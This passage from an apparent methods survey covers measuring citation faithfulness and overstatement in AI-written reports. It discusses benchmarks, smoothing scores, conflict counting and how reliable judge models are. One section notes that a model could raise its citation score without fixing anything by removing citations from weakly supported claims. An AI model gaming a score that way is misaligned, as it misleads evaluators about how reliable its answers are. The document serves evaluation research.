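| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same under the lenient rule, which accepts partial support, but GPT-5.4 did about twice as well as Opus 5 under the strict rule, which requires full support. Haiku's main problem was that nearly half of its claims had no accurate quote.

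The next table counts Zhang and colleagues' four types of shortfall across all 14 models.

| Type | What the claim does | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Adds something that isn't in the quote | 2,725 | 87% |
| Strength inflation | Turns "may consider" into "should", or drops a hedge | 293 | 9% |
| Scope inflation | Extends a finding about one group to everyone | 115 | 4% |
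| Causal upgrade | Turns an association into a cause | 12 | 0.4% |

The last three types are overstatements in the narrow sense, because the claim goes further than the quote on the same point. They make up 420 of the 7,049 claims with accurate quotes, or about 6%. If a claim both overstated a point and added a new one, the judge recorded the overstatement, so few overstatements were counted as additions.

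Causal upgrades are rare partly because the study counts them only when the quote contains a word that expresses an association, such as "linked". The island report's "appeared to lose fewer bees" has no such word, so "prevents winter losses" would be classed as another type, probably strength inflation. Clinical guidelines also consist largely of recommendations, so they contain fewer associations for a model to upgrade. An evaluator who tests summaries of observational studies should expect more causal upgrades and use a broader definition.

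When the researchers had a model search the guideline sections for the missing evidence, it found some for about 94% of the partly supported claims with additions, so most of the additions weren't invented. Counting these claims as supported would raise Opus 5's share of supported claims from 37% to 85%. A program confirmed that the recovered passages were quoted word for word, but only the model judged whether they supported the claims, so the true figure may be lower.

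Part of the problem was the prompt, which asked for a "SHORT" quote. When the researchers asked instead for a quote that supports every point in the claim, strict support rose by an average of 11 percentage points, and Opus 5's share of fully supported claims rose from 37% to 54%. Sentence length also mattered, as the quotes fully supported 59% of Opus 5's claims of fewer than 25 words but only 28% of those with 35 words or more. Zhang and colleagues graded whole sentences, so one unsupported detail could make a sentence fail even if it had several correct details. Grading atomic claims separately would reduce this effect.

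A low strict score can therefore mean that a model overstated its source, invented a detail or chose too short a quote. The evaluator needs to grade against the full text as well as the quote to tell these cases apart.

### One answer, three scores

Suppose an answer about the island treatment contains 120 claims, and the model cites a source for 100 of them. The sources fully support 60 of the cited claims, partly support 30 and don't support the other 10. The answer's score depends on how the scoring rule treats partly supported claims and claims without a citation.

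| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial support, cited claims only | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Full support, cited claims only | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Full support, all claims | 60 / 120 | 50% |

The lenient rule counts all 30 partly supported claims as successes, including any like "prevents winter losses in honeybees", so overstatement in these claims does not lower the 90% score. If the model rewrote all 30 to match their sources exactly, the score would still be 90%.

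The 60% score counts those claims as failures, but it leaves out the 20 uncited claims. A model could therefore raise its score by removing the citation from every claim whose source doesn't fully support it. The remaining 60 cited claims would all have full support, so the model would score 100% without correcting anything. The score for all claims would stay at 50%. That score measures how much of the answer a reader can confirm from the citations, although some of the uncited claims may well be true.

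None of the three scores gives the rate of overstatement. Suppose that, of the 30 partly supported claims, 12 go further than their source on the same point and 18 add a new detail. Then 12% of the cited claims are overstated. An evaluator should report this rate alongside the strict score, because the two kinds of error need different corrections. The model should weaken the 12 overstated claims, and either find a source for the added detail in the other 18 or delete it.

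### Long reports with many searches

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. A program extracted each citation, and the researchers checked whether the link worked, whether the page was about the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Page supports the facts |
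|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who opened a few links and glanced at the pages would think that all six models were reliable. GPT-5 mini did worst of the six at citing sources that supported its claims, although it did best in the clinical test. In this test it had to find and keep track of its own sources, rather than quote from a few sections that the researchers had chosen, so its clinical result is weak evidence of how it performs as a research agent.

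The comparison may rest on fewer reports than it seems to. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 research questions, but their results suggest that each model answered only 30. The share of questions for which a model produced a report with valid citations is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, and five of the 14 models have percentages, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, that are impossible with 130 questions.

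The fact check also has only two grades, and it passes a claim if the page supports the facts or is consistent with them. The claim "prevents winter losses" is arguably consistent with a page that reports fewer losses, so some overstated claims could pass.

In another experiment, the researchers varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed the fact check.

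| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have too many sources. But a model that searches more may also write more detailed claims, which are harder to support. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving a model the same claims to write about with 5, 20 or 100 pages in the prompt.

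On an obscure topic, extra searches may find only loosely related pages. After finding the island report, a model might find studies of other bee treatments and cite them for claims about this one. An evaluator should record how many searches the model made and test with the setting users will have.

### Errors in papers by human authors

Researchers cite invalid references too, but much less often than models that write them from memory. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. Their program flagged 2,530, and 16 assistants spent about a month checking these by hand. They confirmed 739 as invalid, or about one in 3,000 of all the references. Of the invalid ones, 603 were untraceable and the rest had errors such as a wrong title.

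The true number is probably higher. The researchers read 400 references that the program had accepted and found no missed errors. But with a sample of that size, up to about 0.75% of the accepted references could still be invalid, more than 20 times the rate they found.

The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Some authors now use AI to write references, so only the earlier papers are a reasonable human baseline. Copying also spreads errors, and the same invalid reference appeared in 16 of the papers. In a survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% of authors admitted copying reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

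These figures measure only whether references are valid. The relevant comparison for overstatement is the rate of quotation errors, in which an author cites a real source for a claim it doesn't support. Human authors also make these errors, including some whose muscle-disease papers Greenberg studied.

An evaluator can compare models with human writers by mixing the models' sentences with cited sentences on the same topics from published review articles. The judge should grade all the sentences by the same rules, without knowing who wrote each one. A model whose sources fully support 60% of its sentences is close to normal practice if the human rate is 65%, but far below it if the human rate is 95%.

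## Testing conclusions drawn from many sources

Suppose four more teams test the island beekeepers' treatment. Three of the five trials, including the original, are in lowlands and find that treated hives lose fewer bees. The other two are in mountains and find no difference. A model reads all five and writes that "trials show that treated hives lose fewer bees in winter", citing the three lowland trials. It cites the mountain trials elsewhere in its report, but only for the dose.

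All three citations support the sentence, so it would pass a citation check. It would still mislead a beekeeper in the mountains, because the evidence as a whole is mixed.

In October 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues published SmoothScore, a method for measuring how far a report's conclusions go beyond its sources. They call this kind of overstatement smoothing. A smoothed claim is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies.

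### How SmoothScore works

GPT-5 mini first extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight. Each is a complete passage of one to three sentences, including any adjacent hedge, condition or contrast. The prompt describes keeping only the assertive half of a hedged statement as the worst possible error.

The model then searches the full text of every document the report cites, including those cited for other claims. A supporting search collects findings that back the conclusion. A separate sceptical search collects findings that contradict or limit it, and labels those that only confirm a limit the conclusion already states. In the bee example, the sceptical search should find the mountain results even though the model cited those trials only for the dose.

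Next, the model groups the findings by aspect, the part of the claim they concern. For the bee claim, one aspect might be where the treatment works and another its cost. Findings for and against the claim on the same aspect go into the same group, so the judge can compare lowland results with mountain results.

Finally, GPT-5 reads the grouped evidence and scores the conclusion from 1 to 5, according to the smallest change that would make it faithful.

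| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat and leave the rest as it is |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty, comparison or cause, but keep the main direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Singha Roy and colleagues call a score of 3 or more "material smoothing" and a score of 4 or more "severe smoothing". The bee claim would probably score 3, because adding "in lowland trials" would correct it.

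The judge isn't supposed to count findings for and against. In one worked example, a report predicted that a form of reinforcement learning in which a program can check the answers would become "a mainstream component" of training for reasoning models. The searches found 61 items for the claim and 77 against it, but the claim scored only 2. Most of the items against it showed that the method doesn't work everywhere, which is consistent with the prediction.

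The judge's instructions are not fully consistent. They first tell it to find the smallest repair and base the score on it, but later tell it to decide from the balance of evidence and treat the repair as a consequence of that decision. Its scores still agreed with one human annotator's about as well as a second annotator's did.

### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, two open research agents (DR Tulu and QUEST), and four models with web search. The table gives results for ResearcherBench, the largest of their four datasets, which has 65 questions about AI research. The last column is the share of cited links that the system opened.

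| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more | Documents per report | Links opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% | 9.9 | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% | 8.6 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% | 18.8 | 1% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% | 9.8 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% | 21.6 | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% | 17.4 | 0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% | 39.2 | Unknown |

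Results were similar on the other three datasets. Every system materially smoothed at least 22% of its conclusions on every dataset, and Gemini smoothed at least 85%. These rates apply to open-ended questions that require synthesizing many sources. The researchers selected only such questions from two of the datasets, so the rates probably don't apply to simple factual questions.

Gemini cited the most documents and wrote the longest reports, but something else about the systems probably explains most of the difference in their scores. Citing more documents could artificially raise a report's score (higher is worse), because it gives the sceptical search more chances to find an objection. If that were the main reason for the difference, a system's reports with more citations should also score worse than its other reports, and on average they hardly did. The correlation between the number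 of documents and the score was 0.03 within systems, compared with 0.37 across them.

The wording of the question also seemed to matter. Asking which of two methods is more promising invites the model to choose one and drop the qualifications. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed this when reading the reports but didn't measure it. An evaluator could test it by giving the model the same sources and asking both "Which treatment works better?" and "What do the trials show about each treatment?"

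### Three ways a synthesis goes too far

One pattern is unsupported composition, where a model combines separate findings into a conclusion that nobody tested. A report contained the claim, which scored 3, that using three techniques together "ensures" that very large models can run without a sharp rise in delay. Each technique can reduce computation in some settings, but the sources contain no test of them together and no evidence that their benefits add up.

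In scope expansion, a model states a result from particular conditions as if it held generally. For example, one report stated that models based on self-attention, a common way for a model to relate parts of its input, need far fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting. Some image models of this kind do need less computation in particular comparisons, but others have at least as many parameters as the models they are compared with, and overfit when training data is scarce. The claim scored 4.

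The third pattern, premature closure, is presenting an open problem as solved. One report claimed that a method for training models across several hospitals without pooling their data "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the hospitals' data while strictly preserving privacy. According to the sources, the method reduces both problems, but performance still falls as the data differ more, and privacy attacks remain possible. The judge gave the report's claim a 5.

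Scope expansion and premature closure can also occur when a model restates a single source. Unsupported composition requires at least two findings, and a citation check is particularly likely to miss it because each part of the claim has a supporting source.

### Pages the models never opened

GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 links it cited on ResearcherBench, or 19%, and 45 of its 65 reports cited no page that it had opened. It worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters. Extracts that short can easily omit a result's conditions.

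Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 34 of 1,458 links, or 2%. This figure is harder to interpret because Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form. Sonnet may have read more of each page in its search results than the researchers could see.

Opening pages doesn't guarantee a careful conclusion. QUEST opened 74% of its links but smoothed about twice as many conclusions as Luna. When QUEST opens a page, another model reads it and returns only an extract and a summary chosen to suit QUEST's stated goal. If the goal is to find evidence that a treatment works, the extract could leave out evidence that it doesn't.

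To test whether reading more would help, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet rewrite their reports on 61 of the questions. In one condition, they turned off web search and put the full text of the documents each model had cited into the prompt. In another, they kept web search but added instructions to state the conditions of each result, report disagreements, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion and avoid conclusive language that the sources don't clearly justify. A third condition used both changes. The table shows the share of conclusions with a score of 3 or more.

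| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Together, the two changes cut material smoothing by more than half in both models. The combined drop was larger than the sum of the separate drops (17 points versus about 10 for Luna, and 36 versus 27 for Sonnet). A plausible reason is that a model can state a finding's conditions only if it has been given them, and even then may omit them unless asked.

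This is stronger evidence about causes than most studies of citations, preference training or fine-tuning, because it changes the suspected causes and compares the resulting claims with their sources. It suggests models can often match a conclusion to its evidence but don't do so reliably by default. It doesn't explain the overstatements that remain, or why the models ignored some of the evidence when they had the full documents but no instructions.

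The instructions also closely match the judge's criteria. A model could follow them by hedging everything, and SmoothScore has no penalty for a conclusion that is weaker than the evidence. The published examples suggest that this wasn't the usual result, though the researchers chose them by hand. One original report on how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones advised against ever permanently freezing important parameters, although the sources included evidence that freezing works. The new version listed freezing as one option among several, and its score improved from 4 to 1.

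Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026), in *CalBrief*, showed that correcting for overstatement can go too far. They collected 96 conclusions from 16 small sets of papers, and people labelled the support for each as moderate or weak. A system with explicit rules for judging the strength of evidence matched 3% of the labels. Always answering "moderate" would have matched 64%.

Much of this failure came from letting the system also answer "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence", which never matched because the human labels didn't include them. The system's rules were also too strict. The annotators accepted a conclusion as moderately supported if it stayed within the conditions tested, while the system could downgrade the same conclusion because nobody had tested it elsewhere. Even "treated hives on one island lost fewer bees" might count as uncertain under that rule.

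### Counting documents for and against

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method. It splits an answer into atomic claims and, for each claim, has a model label every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

They report two figures. The first is the share of claims in conflict. The second is the average, over all claims, of:

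contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Three trials support the bee claim and two contradict it, so the claim is in conflict and its ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. Lower ratios are meant to indicate a better answer.

The labels are fairly accurate when the conflict is explicit. On 2,293 test items, the method correctly identified 90% of the claims with conflicting evidence and 98% of those without. When the researchers read 50 of the method's errors, they attributed 28 to mistakes or outdated answers in the test data.

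ConflictScore can miss overstatement when no document contradicts the claim. Suppose all five bee trials took place in lowlands and found a benefit, and the model wrote that the treatment works everywhere. ConflictScore counts partial support as support, so it might count all five trials as support and find no conflict. SmoothScore's judge is supposed to check whether the claim's scope goes beyond the evidence.

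It can also penalise a fair answer. If a report includes the statements "one trial found fewer losses" and "another found no difference", a judge may mark each as conflicting with the other trial, even though the two statements together describe the evidence accurately. Liu and colleagues suggest this as one reason instructions to acknowledge disagreement had little effect in their experiment. They gave three models conflicting web pages and asked for 100 short reports. With the most detailed instructions, the share of claims in conflict fell from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 mini and rose from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B.

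In SmoothScore's experiment, by contrast, full documents and similar instructions together cut material smoothing by more than half. The models, topics and source texts also differed, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference in results. Scoring the same reports with both methods would show how much the scoring method contributes.

Another weakness of ConflictScore is that it gives every document equal weight. If two websites copy the island report, its finding from 24 hives counts as three supporting documents. This matters more when sources are few, so an evaluator who uses ConflictScore on an obscure topic should remove such copies first. SmoothScore's judge, by contrast, is instructed to treat restatements of one finding as a single piece of evidence.

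Even an imperfect conflict check can help a model correct itself. When Liu and colleagues told four models about the detected conflicts and asked them to answer again, accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions rose by one to four percentage points.

### Evidence missing from the report

SmoothScore uses only the documents that a report cites. If the model had never cited the mountain trials, the lowland trials would be the only evidence and the bee claim could score 1. *DeepFact* (2026) lists errors in research reports and distinguishes failing to gather counter-evidence from selecting only the favourable evidence when writing.

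Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured how a search can produce a one-sided set of documents. For each question, they scored every study in a fixed pool from −1 to 1, according to which side it supports and how strongly. They then compared the pool's average score with the average for the studies an agent opened. If each lowland bee trial scored 1 and each mountain trial scored 0, the pool's average would be 0.6, but the average for an agent that opened only the lowland trials would be 1.

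The researchers tested agents built on two models with 200 medical questions and 3,169 studies. For each question, they listed the same studies in different orders in the search results. The average score of the opened studies differed by 0.24 between lists that put supporting studies first and lists that put opposing studies first. An agent could therefore reach different conclusions from the same studies, even with every citation correct.

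They also developed a statistical correction that predicts the scores of unopened studies and adjusts for how likely the agent was to choose each one. It reduced the effect of order from 0.24 to 0.15, but the average error fell by only 9%. The correction requires a known pool and a record of the agent's choices, which some commercial systems don't provide. When a topic has only five trials, an evaluator can read them all instead.

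Finding every relevant document can be difficult even in a small field. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. A published review had already identified 102 articles that mention it, so the researchers could count how many of them each tool missed.

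Five tools found between 7 and 42 of the articles. Limited access caused much of the shortfall. After one of the researchers logged in to a university library, Codex found 82 articles instead of 42 and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. A report on a search should therefore state what the tool could access.

Al Kalbani and colleagues also gave three tools all 102 articles. The tools correctly identified the 18 in which the Spanish plume was important, but they also classified as important between 40% and 79% of the 84 that only mentioned it in passing. Lack of access therefore explains many of the missing articles, but not why the tools exaggerated the relevance of articles they had. Two experts who didn't know which tool had written each synthesis found the syntheses largely accurate but lacking in insight.

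Where experts have reviewed the evidence, an evaluator can use their conclusion as the reference. Polzak and Lozano (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the same studies that medical experts had used. The models were overconfident and, unlike the experts, were not sceptical of low-quality findings. Newer models may do better. Giving models the studies avoids incomplete searches, but few obscure topics have an expert review.

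### When overstated prior work leads to hedging

Suppose a researcher asks whether anyone has tested the bee treatment on bumblebees, and nobody has. A model replies that the honeybee trials have largely answered the question, although some details may remain open. The model has overstated what the trials cover, which makes it too cautious about calling the question new.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested for this error in November 2026 with 40 questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and Zyskind excluded them from the models' searches. He first gave six models an ordinary request to check whether anyone had studied the question. In a separate session, he gave them the papers they had retrieved earlier and required a yes or no answer.

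He defines the reporting gap as:

reporting gap = share of separate judgments that say "not studied" − share of ordinary answers that clearly describe the question as open

| Model | Judged "not studied" | Clearly described as open | Reporting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 points |
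| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 points |

One question was whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share. GPT-6 Sol's ordinary answer began, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." In its separate judgment, it answered no. The paper it had cited tested different privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

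The models had no similar difficulty with questions that somebody had already answered. When Zyskind gave them the paper containing the answer, they clearly said in 88–100% of ordinary answers that the question had been studied.

Part of the reporting gap comes from the format. A yes-or-no question doesn't allow the reply "open, but closely related work exists", which may be the most useful one. Zyskind counts an answer as hedged if it calls the question open but says that related work has mostly answered it. That description would be fair if the related work had in fact done so.

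The claims about individual papers are therefore better evidence of overstatement. Zyskind graded how much of a question each cited paper covered, from 0 for unrelated to 4 for a complete answer. A model makes a near-match claim if it describes a paper as a complete answer or as differing from the question in only one core part, such as the method or outcome. The claim is wrong if an independent check finds that the paper differs in several core parts or covers even less.

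On the 40 conference questions, 34 of the 43 near-match claims were wrong. When asked to check the papers separately, usually with the full text, the models rejected 31 of those 34.

Zyskind also altered questions that published papers had answered. When he changed two parts of a question or moved it to a distant field, three models made 138 wrong near-match claims. In separate checks, the models rejected 120 of these claims. They also kept 230 of 245 correct claims about questions with only one changed part, so they weren't rejecting everything. GPT-6 Astra provided both the independent grades and some of the answers, which could inflate the agreement. But when Zyskind left out Astra's answers to the conference questions, the other models still rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims.

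As in the SmoothScore experiment, models assessed evidence more accurately when they had the full documents and specific instructions to compare a claim with them.

### Capability and rebuilt answers

More capable models had larger reporting gaps. Zyskind gave 22 models the same papers and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between their gaps and their scores on a general capability index. Capability also correlated with the accuracy of the yes-or-no judgments, at 0.65.

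The second correlation partly explains the first. A model that correctly judges more open questions as unstudied will have a larger gap even if its ordinary answers stay the same. But on the conference questions, the share of ordinary answers that plainly described the question as open also fell as capability rose (correlation −0.75). Capability doesn't fully determine the gap, as GPT-6 Luna and Astra show, and its correlation with the gap was weaker among the 16 newest models (0.59).

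Close prior work was one cause of the hedging. Zyskind gave the six main models an open question with four related papers, then replaced only the closest paper with one on the same general topic. Hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%, although the right answer did not change.

To correct the ordinary answers, he put the models' separate judgments into a fixed template. The rebuilt answer first states whether anyone has studied the question, then explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered. The share of open questions described clearly rose from 8% to 95% for Astra, and from 52% to 92% across all six models when each was given the same papers. Simply asking the models to state their judgment first raised the share only to 63%, because they still exaggerated the earlier work.

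The rebuilt answers are clear by design, so the increase doesn't show that the models learned to write better ones. The template also repeats any error in the separate judgment. Zyskind had two other models read the answers as researchers deciding whether to start the project. These models recommended explaining how the project differed from earlier work after reading 52% of the ordinary answers and 49% of the rebuilt ones, so the clearer wording made little difference overall. A second pair of models responded more strongly, and nobody has tested human readers.

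### Conclusions on obscure topics

Neither SmoothScore nor Zyskind's experiments compare well-known and obscure subjects. ResearcherBench concerns AI, and most of Zyskind's questions concern machine learning, a field with thousands of papers. An evaluator therefore can't use their error rates to estimate how often models would overstate the evidence on a treatment with five trials.

Some of Zyskind's results suggest that models might exaggerate prior work less on obscure topics. Removing the closest paper reduced hedging by 47 points when the model didn't remember that paper, but by only 14 points when it did. On obscure subjects, fewer close papers exist, and models should remember fewer papers. He also made up questions by combining real terms, some of which appeared together in published work more often than others. Answers implied prior study for 1% of the strangest combinations, compared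 with 19% of the most plausible ones. But rare combinations may also sound absurd, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of obscurity.

SmoothScore could have the opposite problem and miss overstatements. Its sceptical search looks for findings that limit a claim, and its instructions exclude statements that only describe a study's setting. If the island report is the only source, nothing contradicts the claim that the treatment works everywhere, and its sample of only 24 hives might not count as evidence against that claim. An evaluator should therefore give the judge the number, size and location of the studies, along with their findings.

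The Spanish plume study comes closer to covering an obscure topic, since the literature is small and most articles mention the subject only briefly. The tools tended to exaggerate those brief mentions, which suggests that the error can also occur in narrow fields. But the study included no well-known topic for comparison, so it can't show whether obscurity makes the error more common.

A direct test would need to match obscure questions with well-known ones that have the same number of sources and a similar degree of disagreement among the sources' results. The evaluator would give the model all the documents for each question, so that differences in search couldn't affect the outcome. The judge would record conclusions that were too weak as well as too strong.

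## Checking the judge and reporting the result

If a judge model flags 24% of a model's claims as overstated, the true rate could be higher or lower, because the judge misses some overstatements and flags some faithful claims. To estimate these errors, people need to label a sample of the same claims without seeing the judge's verdicts.

### What the agreement figures mean

The table shows how well people agreed with each other and with the judge in four studies.

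| What they rated | People with people | Judge with people | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a cited source supports a claim | 92.5% | 87.9% | Same verdict |
| How much of a clinical claim its quotes support | 0.853 | 0.858 and 0.810 | Cohen's kappa |
| How far a conclusion exceeds its evidence | 58% | 56% | Same score from 1 to 5 |
| Which of two texts sounds more certain | 0.34 | 0.47 | Kendall's tau |

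The first row comes from HalluHard, the test of longer conversations by Fan and colleagues. Two postgraduate students checked about 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, which took around ten hours. SAFE, the older method that reads only search snippets, agreed with them on 81.8% of claims. HalluHard's judge agreed with them on only about seven more claims, so another sample could give a different result.

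Simple agreement can look high when nearly all claims get the same verdict. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 90% of claims. If each passes half the claims, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.80. If each passes 90%, chance would produce 82%, and kappa is only 0.44.

In the clinical study, Zhang and colleagues also compared their judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with two other judge models. Kappa was 0.788 with GPT-5 mini and 0.647 with Grok 4.3. These figures measure consistency between models, not accuracy, since two judges can make the same mistake.

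The third row looks poor partly because an exact match on a five-point scale is hard. Singha Roy and colleagues had two human annotators score 73 conclusions for SmoothScore, their measure of overstated synthesis. The annotators' scores were within one point of each other 96% of the time, and the judge was within one point of the first annotator 93% of the time. When the researchers compared only whether scores were 3 or more, the kappa between the two annotators was 0.62.

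For the last row, Belem and colleagues collected ratings of 240 pairs of texts from 129 people. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of raters, was about 0.25, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. One person's rating of certainty therefore poorly predicts another's, although an average over several people can be fairly stable.

Belem and colleagues therefore compared each rater with the average of the others. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two sets of ratings order the same items, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Without ties, a tau of 0.47 would mean the judge and the average rating put about 74% of comparisons in the same order, compared with 67% for a tau of 0.34. The judge had a small advantage because it read each pair twice, once in each order, which cancels some random error.

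These four results can't be ranked. A tau of 0.47 can't be compared with 56% agreement, because the two numbers measure different things on different tasks. Even two kappas can differ because one sample had more borderline claims. It is fairer to compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, on the same items and with the same statistic.

### Errors that don't cancel out

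A judge can agree well with people and still give a biased rate. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom did the labelling, sorted 70 claims by the judge's verdict. The table shows how many each annotator considered fully supported.

| Judge's verdict | Claims | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Partly supported | 30 | 4 | 5 |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 10 | 0 | 1 |

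The judge gave the stricter rating in every disagreement, including those between partial support and none, so all its mistakes lowered the models' scores.

The sample contains far more unsupported claims than the full set, so an evaluator has to correct each verdict separately. The judge marked 3,902 of the 7,049 claims (55%) as fully supported and 3,027 as partly supported. If the first annotator would accept 4 in 30 of the partly supported claims as fully supported, the fully supported share rises to about 61%. The second annotator's labels give 63%. The correction is rough because 4 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 30%.

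The choice of judge also affects the models' scores more than their ranking. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the three judges found full support for 73.5%, 67.6% and 53.6% of claims, but all three ranked GPT-5 mini first and Kimi K3 last among the 14 models. Comparisons between models are therefore safer to report than absolute figures, such as a quarter of a model's claims lacking full support.

### Known faults of judge models

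Judges that compare two texts may favour one because of its position, so Belem and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders. A follow-up analysis suggested that in most pairs with contradictory verdicts, the two texts expressed about the same level of certainty.

A judge may also favour answers from its own model family. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of this when they changed judges. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score fell by 4.9 percentage points when GPT-5 mini replaced it as judge, compared with an average fall of 2.1 points. But the two Gemini models' scores fell further, so self-preference is not the obvious explanation.

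Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to judge several GPT models, and an older classifier ranked them the same way. This gives some support to comparisons between GPT models, but it doesn't show whether the judge was lenient to all of them. A second judge from another developer would help to check for that.

The evidence on how hedging affects judge models is mixed. Belem and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, including a test of judge models by Lee and colleagues, as evidence that expressions of certainty or doubt can sway models' judgments of accuracy. A judge with this fault might pass a false claim because it sounds certain, or reject an accurate one because it contains "may". Judges can also reward hedges, as in a 2026 study by Liao and colleagues, where reviewing models gave lower scores to rewrites from which the researchers had removed unsupported qualifications.

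An evaluator can test a judge by changing only the hedge. In the beehive example, the source says that treated hives "appeared to lose fewer bees". The judge should pass a claim with the same wording and flag "lost fewer bees" as too strong. The evaluator then changes the source to say "lost fewer bees". The judge should now pass the plain claim and flag the hedged one as too weak. A judge that rates the same claim higher both times is responding to the claim's style rather than to how well it matches the source.

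Judges also apply standards inconsistently. In one HalluHard case, a model attributed a general rule about puns in trademarks to a ruling on the name "Fish-Fri". The judge passed this clear overstatement of scope, although the ruling contains no such rule. In another case, the same judge rejected a summary of a book on learning because it added sample questions for teachers. A different judge accepted the questions as harmless illustrations. The two students disagreed for similar reasons, as one wanted the source's own terms and the other accepted a paraphrase. Written rules with borderline examples should reduce such disagreements.

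### When the judge can't find or read the source

Some errors come from the search rather than the judgment. Fan and colleagues had a reviewer check the judge's decisions on 100 claims about legal cases. The reviewer agreed with 94% of the verdicts on references and 86% of those on content, although seeing the judge's decisions may have raised both figures. The most common problem with references was that the search had returned too little evidence. Once, the judge rejected a real appeals court opinion because it couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers.

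Under HalluHard's rules, a rejected reference makes the whole claim a hallucination. But if a page fails to load, the judge should record a technical problem, not a hallucination. Missing evidence can therefore count against a model or not, depending on why it is missing.

The way evaluators count claims whose sources the judge can't read matters more on obscure topics, where the only source may be a scanned report or a page behind a paywall. Suppose that, of 100 claims, 60 are faithful, 15 are overstated and 25 have a source that the judge can't read. The overstatement rate is 40% if the unreadable cases count as errors, 15% if they count as passes and 20% if the evaluator leaves them out. Evaluators should put these claims in a separate category and look for the sources by hand. If some sources remain unreadable, the report should give a lower limit that counts those claims as passes and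 an upper limit that counts them as errors.

### Correcting the rate for judge errors

Two numbers describe how often the judge is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of overstated claims that it flags, and specificity is the share of all other claims that it passes. If p is the true rate of overstatement, the judge will flag:

flagged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

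p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

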